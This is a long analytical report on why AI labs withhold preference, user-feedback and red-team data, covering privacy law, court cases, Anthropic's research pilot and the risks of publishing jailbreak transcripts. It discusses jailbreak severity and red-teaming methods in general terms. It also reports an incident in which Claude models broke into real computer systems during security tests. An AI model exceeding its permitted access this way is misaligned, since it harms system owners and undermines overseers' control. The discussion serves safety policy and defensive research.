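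Of the items California requires developers to disclose, the types of labels come closest to covering preference data. A developer could answer that item in one line, such as "pairs of responses, with a human choice between them". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists no label types. It mentions information that users and "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate, and gives the combined size of all its datasets as trillions of tokens. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets in its California disclosure, although Anthropic addressed the required items one by one and added some explanation.

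OpenAI gave about as little detail in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) devotes two sentences to the data that the company and its vendors create. According to the summary, this data helps models improve on a wide variety of tasks, and one example is data representing office work, produced by experienced professionals. OpenAI names no vendor and doesn't mention preference data, so readers can't tell whether the company bought any, or how much.

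*GPAI Training Transparency*, AIAL's running assessment, grades these summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's Claude models get a C and a D+. Two models from the French developer Pleias get an A+ for both, so a company can fill in the form well. AIAL has found 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but lack it. The EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rule since August 2026, is investigating.

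In its August review, AIAL also found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training, and that no provider listed the specific websites it had crawled, although the form calls for them. Companies afraid of being sued would leave out this information, but the providers were also vague about much else, including which models a summary covered.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's training data law in December 2025, calling its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It has since argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI has therefore told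 a court that it keeps data secret because of competition, although it has an obvious interest in making the harm sound large. California replied that xAI hadn't identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a judge refused to block the law while the case continues and criticised the company for "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

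xAI also argues that the act violates its right to free speech by forcing it to describe how it builds Grok. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, so the act remains in force. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If a short summary raises that question, a law requiring the underlying comparisons would face a harder fight.

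### Obstacles a lab could remove

Contractual bans on publication predate ChatGPT, which launched on November 30, 2022. Scale AI's *Master Software and Services Agreement* (2022), in force from May 20 to December 1 of that year, contains the same ban on publishing output without consent. The ban therefore wasn't a response to ChatGPT, and its existence can't by itself explain why releases became rarer afterwards. It could still have mattered more as labs moved from small groups of freelancers, like those Anthropic hired directly in 2022, to large contracts with vendors.

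Labs also seem able to get permission. OpenAI published comparisons from Scale's labellers in 2019, so it must have had either different terms or Scale's consent. Nvidia later negotiated permission to release data of its own. Vendors prefer well-known clients, which gives a frontier lab more bargaining power than a newcomer. Lambert describes vendors that delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. A small buyer in that position may not want to use its limited influence to get publication rights. If Scale supplied any of the comparisons for Llama 2, Meta should have little trouble getting Scale's consent to release them, now that it owns 49% of the company.

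A lab can't easily negotiate with everyone whose copyright or privacy is at stake, because a large dataset may contain text from thousands of people. It can reduce the problem by publishing only conversations in which its own workers wrote the prompts, and by filtering copied passages and personal details out of the responses. Filtering can't remove the risk that harmful outputs in red-team data will be used against the company, because those outputs are the reason for releasing the data.

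Vendor contracts do least to explain why labs withheld comparisons made by models. A model made the harmlessness comparisons for *Constitutional AI*, and Anthropic had itself hired the red-team prompt writers, so it is hard to see what a vendor could have objected to.

How often contracts stop a release is much less certain. Scale and Appen restrict publication by default in their published terms. The claim that such restrictions are common across the industry is based on Lambert's experience as a buyer, and he doesn't name a dataset that a contract kept private.

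## Why is feedback from chatbot users so hard to publish?

When someone clicks thumbs-down in ChatGPT, OpenAI learns only that one person disliked one response. To learn more, it needs the conversation, which may include a diagnosis, an employer's name or a message from the user's husband. This makes users' feedback much harder to publish than feedback from Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, who made up their messages. But because users have real problems to solve, their feedback can show a lab things that crowdworkers' feedback can't.

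*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak et al., 2024) examined about 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Users had pasted in private emails and text messages word for word. One asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another asked whether it was wrong to have stopped texting a girlfriend. WildChat's creators had already removed personal information once, but a second detector still found some in over 70% of the queries. That figure overstates the danger because it includes the names of organisations and fictional characters. But the queries also contained a passport number, and email and home addresses, many of which belonged to real people. Almost half of the translation requests contained personal information, perhaps because people translate their own letters and documents.

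Nearly 15% of the queries touched on a sensitive subject such as drug use or sexual preferences. Tools that detect personal information often miss these queries because they search for names and numbers, and a question about a drug habit may contain neither.

### What users agree to

OpenAI trains on conversations from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn this off, but if they later click thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Some of its feedback data may therefore come from people who had opted out of training and didn't realise that rating a response made an exception. OpenAI trains on business customers' conversations only if they opt in, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

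Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in 2025. According to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), it had previously trained on consumer chats only if users explicitly opted in. On August 28, Anthropic gave people on its Free, Pro and Max plans until October 8 to decide whether it could train on their new and resumed chats (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler, who works for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, described it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't.

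When a user gives a Claude response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the entire conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's account before using it to check how well its services work, do research, study how people behave and train models.

Neither company lists publication among the ways it uses these chats. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* tells users that their data is used "solely to make Claude better for everyone". A user who accepted that has let one company's staff and software process a conversation, but publishing it would let anybody read it, including the user's employer. Training also carries some risk of exposure, since models can memorise and repeat text, but a published file would contain the whole conversation.

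### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her manager that she has epilepsy. She doesn't give her name, but she mentions that she is a dental hygienist, that she keeps bees, and which town she lives in. None of these details is secret or embarrassing. If the town has 30,000 people, 20 of them dental hygienists, and one person in 100 keeps bees, there is an 83% chance that none of the other 19 hygienists does (0.99^19 ≈ 0.83). Someone who reads the conversation could identify her by finding the same face on a dental practice's website and in the beekeeping club's photographs, and would then know that she has epilepsy.

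A filter that removes names, phone numbers and email addresses would leave the town, the job and the bees in place. A stricter filter could delete them, but whether the chatbot gave good advice depends partly on the job, because a hygienist works with sharp instruments in patients' mouths. Researchers who want to know if a response deserved its thumbs-down often need the details that make the conversation identifiable.

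The identifying details don't have to come from a single conversation. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published each user's country and state and replaced their IP address with a hash, a code that conceals the address but is always the same for the same address. They acknowledge that researchers could use the hashes to link one person's conversations, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, did so. Its user-level results come with the caution that a hash may not correspond to exactly one person. Still, a reader who recognised the hygienist in one chat might be able to find her others. Zhao and colleagues considered it infeasible to trace a conversation to an individual, which seems too confident for users who describe themselves in detail.

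### Duties that continue after publication

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company can do with conversations it already has. Under its purpose limitation rule, a company must specify why it is collecting personal data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards, so a lab may have legal ways to share some data with a university. The lab would have a much weaker case for letting anyone download the same data for any reason.

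People can also ask a company to erase their data, although the right has exceptions. A company that has made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about the request, but it may not know who they are and can't make them comply. If the hygienist asks in June for her conversation to be deleted, a lab that published it in March can delete it from its own file but can't recall the copies. When researchers told WildChat's creators about personal information that the dataset's filter had missed, the creators took steps to remove it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). Anyone who had downloaded the earlier version could still have that information.

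Training has a similar problem. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that turning off the model improvement setting in Claude doesn't remove a user's data from models that Anthropic has already trained. But the company still controls that data, unlike data it has published, and can leave it out of the next model.

A user who agrees to publication can't consent for the other people in her conversations. If she pastes in her husband's message and asks how to reply, he hasn't agreed to have it published.

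### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case has tested how far courts will protect these conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wanted to see whether ChatGPT had been giving its articles to users. On May 13, 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted (Willison, 2025). OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of a user's request, and it argued in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order broke its promises to users. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26 under an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to keep what it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

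Besides having chats preserved, the Times had asked for 1.4 billion conversations, and later for 20 million, which OpenAI sampled at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company offered instead to search the sample for chats that might contain text from the Times, or to summarize how people had used ChatGPT. The Times turned down both offers.

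OpenAI lost at each stage. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million chat logs on November 7, 2025, and refused to reconsider on December 2, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI has since complied, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it began filtering out copied passages of books and articles.

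These rulings don't mean that ChatGPT logs are safe to publish. Wang relied on OpenAI removing identifying details and on a court order restricting what the other side could do with the chats. OpenAI said access was limited to the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants, who couldn't make the data public. A public release would keep only the first protection, and the hygienist's case shows that removing identifying details can be weak protection on its own.

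OpenAI has now put 20 million conversations through a process for removing personal information, so the amount of work can't be what stops it from giving university researchers a smaller set under similar restrictions. Its privacy arguments also favoured its side in the copyright lawsuit. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). Anthropic had been willing to produce five million of its users' conversations in a different case.

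### Datasets that asked first

Academic researchers have published about two million chatbot conversations by asking users for permission before they started typing. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website, with no account needed. Users first had to accept an agreement that covered collecting, using and sharing their data. They then had to click "OK" in a second window to confirm that "my data may be published or shared" before they could use the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten languages. AI2's legal team reviewed each release.

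For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked for consent less prominently, in the terms of use of their free website, where people could talk to 25 models, sometimes two at a time. They tried to remove every conversation that contained personal information. They kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them, and included the results of OpenAI's moderation software, which flagged about 5% of conversations.

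ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users shared chats, which other developers later used to train models, including the open chatbot Vicuna. Someone who shares a chat to amuse friends has agreed to let others see it, but may not have thought about it becoming training data. Although users chose which chats to share, Mireshghallah and colleagues still detected personal information in most of the ShareGPT queries they sampled, with much the same mix of types as in WildChat.

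The table uses figures from Zhao and colleagues, who compared the three collections. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, they measured toxicity on a sample of 1,000 examples.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 | 94,145 |
| How users agreed | Two screens, the second only about publication | Terms of use | By choosing chats to share |
| Average length of a user's message, in tokens | 296 | 70 | 94 |
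| Share of turns in English | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| User messages that OpenAI's software flagged as toxic | 6.05% | 3.08% | 0.16% |

The toxicity figures show how much the way researchers collect chats affects who takes part and what they say. People rarely choose to share their most explicit chats. An anonymous service attracts users who don't want such chats on an account in their own name, and sexual content made up nearly nine-tenths of WildChat's flagged user messages. WildChat's creators expected many of its users to work in technology because they hosted the chatbot on a site for AI developers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that free access may also have attracted people with less money or from countries where ChatGPT isn't available.

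A few heavy users can also change which tasks appear most common. Story writing came first in a random sample of WildChat conversations, but requests for explanations came first when Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per hashed address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* used an expanded WildChat of several million conversations but excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, because huge daily spikes suggested that much of the later activity wasn't ordinary conversation.

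The users of LMSYS-Chat-1M were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes their conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the website's default model.

Neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M includes preference labels. Zheng and colleagues' website did collect votes between pairs of responses, and they separately released 33,000 conversations with votes, but they wanted to check the quality of the votes before publishing more. Others have tried to infer preferences from the text. *WildFeedback* (2024) searches WildChat for signs that a user was satisfied or dissatisfied with the previous answer, such as a complaint that the model missed the point. A GPT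 model agreed with human readers on these signs about as well as the readers agreed with one another, but it caught only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. The researchers could measure that weakness because they had the conversations and could ask people to read them.

The main cost of this approach is paying for the chatbot. WildChat's GPT-4 service shut down from July to October 2023 because its budget ran out. A lab already has the chatbot and the users, and could add a box next to the thumbs-down button asking for permission to publish that conversation. The people who ticked it wouldn't be typical users, and some would paste in other people's messages, so staff would still have to review the chats. Privacy is a strong reason for labs not to publish the feedback they already hold, but a much weaker explanation for why they don't ask for feedback they could publish. Zheng and colleagues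 cited competition and data ownership to explain why commercial developers keep their logs private, and didn't mention privacy.

### Anthropic's 2026 research pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried another approach. It kept the conversations on its own servers and let three outside groups ask questions about them: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

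The groups worked through a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes. A researcher writes a question, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, and Claude answers it for each conversation. If the question has fixed answers, the tool counts them. If it is open-ended, the tool groups similar answers and Claude writes a description of each group. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or users. The researcher gets the descriptions and counts but never sees a conversation. The hygienist's conversation would appear only as part of a category such as "people asking how to discuss a health condition at work".

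This was enough for the Stanford group to find that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

The contracts let the groups publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people break its rules, its own confidential information and accuracy. But Anthropic had the final say on what data to hand over. It redacted or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which affected 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study. After reading the groups' drafts, it asked for some corrections to their descriptions of the tool.

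Before publishing the categories, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to try to identify a user from them. Anthropic took its standard from draft European guidelines on anonymisation, under which nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, match them to records held elsewhere or infer anything meaningful about them. The specialists didn't identify anyone, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project because the category's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to require larger groups in future studies.

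Privacy protections for users make mistakes hard to find. Claude's answers depend on how the researcher words a question, and nobody can read the conversations to see whether the resulting categories are right. Anthropic's own staff deal with this by rewriting their questions many times over several weeks. Outside researchers couldn't do the same, because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

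Claude also tends to find what it is asked to look for. If it is asked to criticise every conversation and can't answer "none", it will produce a criticism even where nothing went wrong. It can also exaggerate, and Anthropic warns that it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". When the company first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their category. But that test only covered what the conversations were about, not how well Claude judges its own behaviour or users' feelings, which matter more to alignment researchers. Claude was also assessing conversations it had taken part in, and models have some tendency to favour their own responses.

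Anthropic calls the pilot slow and demanding on its staff, and hasn't decided whether it can expand it. The partnerships began in February, and two of the three groups hadn't finished their write-ups when Anthropic published its account in August. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, so the pilot doesn't show how a critic or a stranger would fare.

### Why totals can't replace the records

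Even if every category were accurate, nobody could train a reward model on the pilot's results, because a statement such as "users often push back when Claude refuses" contains no responses to score.

Totals are nearly as unhelpful for checking an existing reward model. Suppose users compare 1,000 pairs of responses, each with one refusal and one answer, and prefer the refusal in 300. A reward model that also scores the refusal higher in 300 pairs matches the users' total exactly. If those are the same 300 pairs, its ranking matches the users' choice in every pair. If they are 300 different pairs, its ranking is the opposite of the users' choice in 600 pairs and matches it in only 400, which is worse than chance.

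A lab could run an outsider's reward model on its stored user comparisons and report the rate of agreement without showing anyone the conversations. The outsider would learn how often the reward model was wrong, but would still need to read the conversations to find out why.

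## When is it unsafe to publish red-team data?

A transcript in which someone gets a chatbot to misbehave can help developers prevent the behaviour, but also help other people cause it. Anthropic weighed both uses before releasing its red-team transcripts in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against release in an appendix to their paper, so readers can check how well each has held up.

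### The case Anthropic made in 2022

Anthropic wanted red-teamers to share what they learned so that everyone could fix failures sooner, and publishing the data was a simple way to start. Outsiders could use the transcripts to automate red-teaming or to train safety classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text. Other researchers had already published Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a dataset of about 5,000 hostile conversations with much smaller chatbots, and it seemed to be widely used. Ganguli and colleagues also thought it fitting for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), to share data that few outsiders could afford to collect.

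They listed five arguments against release. Someone could train a deliberately harmful model on the data. Critics could create bad press by picking out the nastiest examples as proof that even safety-trained models say bad things. The transcripts could upset readers. The filter for personal information could miss some. The attacks might also expose weaknesses in systems already in use.

Anthropic also consulted academics and representatives of three companies that had deployed language models, who generally favoured release. Ganguli and colleagues still felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions. They wrote that most organisations that do red-teaming have strong incentives not to share the results, which are offensive and may reveal embarrassing or sensitive details about a system. They expected this problem to get worse because red-teaming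 more capable models would uncover worse harms.

### What more capable models changed

Concerns about the harms of publishing red-team data were justified. In 2022 some crowdworkers asked a model for instructions for building a bomb, and Anthropic couldn't reliably tell how dangerous the answers were because it didn't know whether the workers understood explosives. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI rated a model's hacking ability as "Critical" for the first time.

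A transcript can be dangerous because of the model's answer or the tester's messages. Suppose a chemist tests a chatbot's safeguards and gets an accurate answer about making a nerve agent. That answer is dangerous whichever model wrote it. The chemist's messages may also show how to get past the safeguards, and someone else could use the same approach to ask about something different.

A transcript from a weak research model poses little danger. Its answer to a question about nerve agents, for example, is probably wrong or vague, and readers can't try the attack on the model because it isn't public. Transcripts from expert testers are more dangerous, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a correct answer. If a chemist rates an attack 4 out of 4 for success, a reader learns that the instructions would work.

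In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that unlock help with hacking. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily attackers could find it. An already public jailbreak gets the full score for ease of discovery, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. By this measure, publishing a transcript that contains a working jailbreak makes the jailbreak more severe.

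Personal information has also become a stronger reason for caution, because a chatbot that can search the web might find someone's real address. In 2022 Anthropic found a group of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal details, but some of the addresses the models gave were invented.

Offensive content is a weak reason to withhold red-team data. Anthropic asked the workers who reviewed its transcripts how upset the task had made them, and the average answer was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. Only 15 people took part, and they could skip any transcript they didn't want to read, but people who download a dataset with a clear warning can skip transcripts too.

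The argument about cost now applies mostly to expert work. Ordinary attacks have become cheaper because models can write them, as OpenAI's attacker models did for some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Skilled people are still expensive. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours testing the safeguards on Fable 5.1 and sent the model over 6,500 requests. University researchers would struggle to pay for much work of this kind, so they would gain most from expert transcripts, which are also the most likely to be dangerous.

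### Danger or embarrassment?

Labs may withhold all their red-team data to protect safety or to protect their reputations, but the two concerns apply to different transcripts. A correct answer about growing a pathogen could be very dangerous even if no newspaper ever noticed it. A lab concerned only with safety would keep that answer private, but it could publish a chatbot's racist joke, which would embarrass the lab without helping a terrorist.

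Most of the 2022 attacks seem closer to asking for a racist joke than to asking for help with a weapon. Reviewers labelled 1,000 of them by subject, and the most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent misconduct such as lying or cheating, and bullying. A lab could publish many such transcripts today without giving anyone dangerous knowledge. It would still have to check the tester's messages, because an approach that gets a model to tell a racist joke might also get it to help with a weapon.

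Safety is a good reason to withhold some red-team data, but not all of it. Worry about bad press could explain more of the labs' reluctance to publish, and Anthropic has more to lose now that it sells a chatbot.

Labs do publish unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in one set of tests, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A lab may be willing to publish a poor percentage but not the conversation behind it, which is much easier to turn into a headline. That would fit what labs disclose, but it is an inference, and a lab worried only about safety would disclose the same things.

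### What system cards give instead

Frontier labs now report most red-team results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The cards give categories, success rates and a few selected examples.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 by sending it harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of the company's usage policy. The model avoided helping with the harm 94.67% of the time on its own and 99.53% of the time with the instructions it receives on Claude's website, which cut failures by a factor of about 11. The published results also show that the model did worse than Opus 5 mainly on questions about illegal drugs.

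Outsiders can't check what Anthropic counted as a failure. In one example, the model refused to say how much of a drug to inject but then explained how to make an injection safer. Some health workers might consider that advice responsible. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict, and many of the drug-related responses it marked down actively discouraged drug use. If outsiders had the transcripts, they could grade them by a different standard and see whether Fable 5.1 still did worse than Opus 5.

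Results from outside testers raise the same difficulty. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that one showed permitted work and that six of the other ten produced no working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders have only its account of a disagreement about its own product.

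OpenAI reports only scores by category for GPT-6 Astra on difficult conversations based on real use of its products. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Apart from any safety risk, users' privacy is a reason not to publish those conversations. That reason doesn't apply to the attacks generated by OpenAI's own models, but OpenAI reports only scores for those too.

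### Delay, redaction and vetted access

Some red-team data becomes less dangerous to publish over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same result today would get the lowest severity rating, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Correct instructions for making a nerve agent would not become safe with time.

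Releasing a new model doesn't fix the old one's weaknesses. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a fixed set of attacks designed to work on earlier models. Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 refused less often, as OpenAI expected. Publishing those attacks when Astra launched could have harmed anyone still relying on the older models. A safer rule would be to wait until a lab has withdrawn the model and checked that the attacks fail on its successors. Open-weight models would need a stricter rule, because a developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

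Computer security researchers commonly publish flaws after giving the software's owner time to fix them. Anthropic endorses this practice for ordinary software, arguing that the reports help defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for language models, which can be harder to fix than a faulty line of code. Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this by letting the company raise a jailbreak's rating when it has no near-term fix.

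Anthropic could delete a dangerous answer from a transcript and still publish the request and its label. That would be enough for many safety classifiers, which judge only the request. For example, *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a model for detecting harmful requests in specialised fields, used 42,537 prompts from Anthropic's public harmlessness data without their responses. A reward model, however, needs the responses too. Deleting the answer also wouldn't remove a jailbreak from the tester's messages, so the lab would have to delete those as well.

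A lab could instead show complete records to people it trusts. Anthropic already vets organisations that want Mythos, the version of its model with fewer safeguards, through programmes described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It could vet readers of red-team data similarly, although cutting off someone's access to a model is much easier than recovering a copied file.

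One attempt to share transcripts has already helped a lab find a security incident it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

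Vetted reviewers may also see much less than transcripts. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal report. The public got a redacted version. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions. METR expects different terms for future work.

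Every outside group with a copy of red-team data gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models. In May, they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they saw nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

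There is still no agreement on who should decide which of these options is safe. Ganguli and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers had no shared norms for releasing red-team findings. Four years later, after an incident involving Fable 5, Anthropic said that AI companies still had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks (Quartz, 2026). The scale it proposed, and is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, may help with that, but it covers only hacking and doesn't establish when to publish a transcript.

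### Open safety datasets from elsewhere

Universities, research institutes and Nvidia have continued to publish safety data. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents preference data from Peking University. According to *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), each record has two responses with safety labels, and separate judgements of which is more helpful and which is less harmful. Researchers can use these separate judgements to study the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, as they can with Anthropic's 2022 collections.

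AI2 and Nvidia built datasets mainly to train moderation classifiers. *WildGuard* (2024) describes AI2's dataset and says AI2 made it partly because developers had not been transparent about how they trained existing moderation tools. *Aegis2.0* (2025) describes Nvidia's dataset and notes that Meta has not released the data it used to train its Llama Guard classifiers.

| Dataset | What it contains | Main limits |
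|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preference data with 19 categories of harm | Small beside companies' private datasets, and some categories overlap |
| AI2's WildGuardTrain | 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 with responses | GPT-4 produced 85% of it, which restricts commercial use |
| Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 | About 30,000 labelled training examples | Responses come from Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023 |

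Nvidia chose Mistral-7B because its terms allow commercial use. Companies cannot use many earlier datasets. For example, the licence for BeaverTails, another Peking University collection, prohibits commercial use, according to *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025).

None of these datasets contains a frontier lab's own tests of its current chatbot. That makes them safer to publish, but outsiders can't use them to learn how such a chatbot fails. They are more useful for building filters. Nvidia's video-generating system Cosmos, for instance, screens users' requests with a version of Llama Guard that Nvidia trained further on its first Aegis dataset, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). If the filter flags a request as unsafe, Cosmos doesn't make the video.

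Researchers have also kept using Anthropic's 2022 releases. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which scores helpfulness and harm with separate models, took most of its prompts from Anthropic's red-team transcripts and a Peking University dataset. In later rounds, its researchers also wrote new attacks against their latest model. In July 2026, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* still trained on Anthropic's comparisons. But the old data is repetitive. After removing near-duplicates, *ExpGuard* kept only 6,427 of its 42,537 Anthropic prompts. Some of the removed prompts may have duplicated prompts in Aegis 2.0, which *ExpGuard* also used and which includes Anthropic data.

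These examples show that people use the data, but not that it made their models safer. There is even less evidence of misuse. Ganguli and colleagues cited GPT-4chan as an example of a harmful model trained on public data, but an independent researcher had trained it in 2022 on posts from a toxic internet forum. Anyone who wanted an offensive chatbot already had plenty of material, so the 2022 transcripts probably added little to that risk. Accurate answers about weapons, collected by experts from a 2026 model, could add a great deal of risk.

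## What do frontier labs publish instead of training data?

Since 2022, frontier labs have published datasets mostly for testing models rather than training them. The main exception is PRM800K, which OpenAI released in mid-2023. OpenAI had used its 800,000 human labels on individual steps of mathematical solutions to train a reward model.

### Step-by-step labels for mathematics, 2023

A lab can train a reward model for mathematics without human labels by checking each solution's final answer against an answer key. However, bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, and a reward model trained on final answers would learn to rate this solution as good. A person labelling each step would mark the crossing-out as a mistake.

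OpenAI's labellers rated a step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it wasn't wrong but made no progress, and −1 if it was wrong. One problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The model first stated the goal and then a plan, and the labeller gave each step a 0. Next the model wrote 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the labeller gave that step a −1. The labeller then stopped, because for most of the dataset OpenAI only wanted labels up to the first error. The public record includes a code for the labeller and the time spent, a little over four and a half minutes. OpenAI also published its instructions to labellers, so outsiders can compare the labels with them.

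The labels cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, according to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025). For about 95% of the data, OpenAI showed labellers wrong solutions that its reward model at the time had scored highly. Lightman (2023), one of the project's researchers, estimated in the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* that this method needed about 2.6 times fewer labels than choosing solutions at random.

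To test the reward model, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and used the reward model to pick the best one. The chosen solutions were correct for 78% of a held-out set of competition problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking GPT-4's most common answer. Lightman attributed part of the gap between the two reward models to solutions like the pupil's, which had trained the other model to give high scores to bad reasoning.

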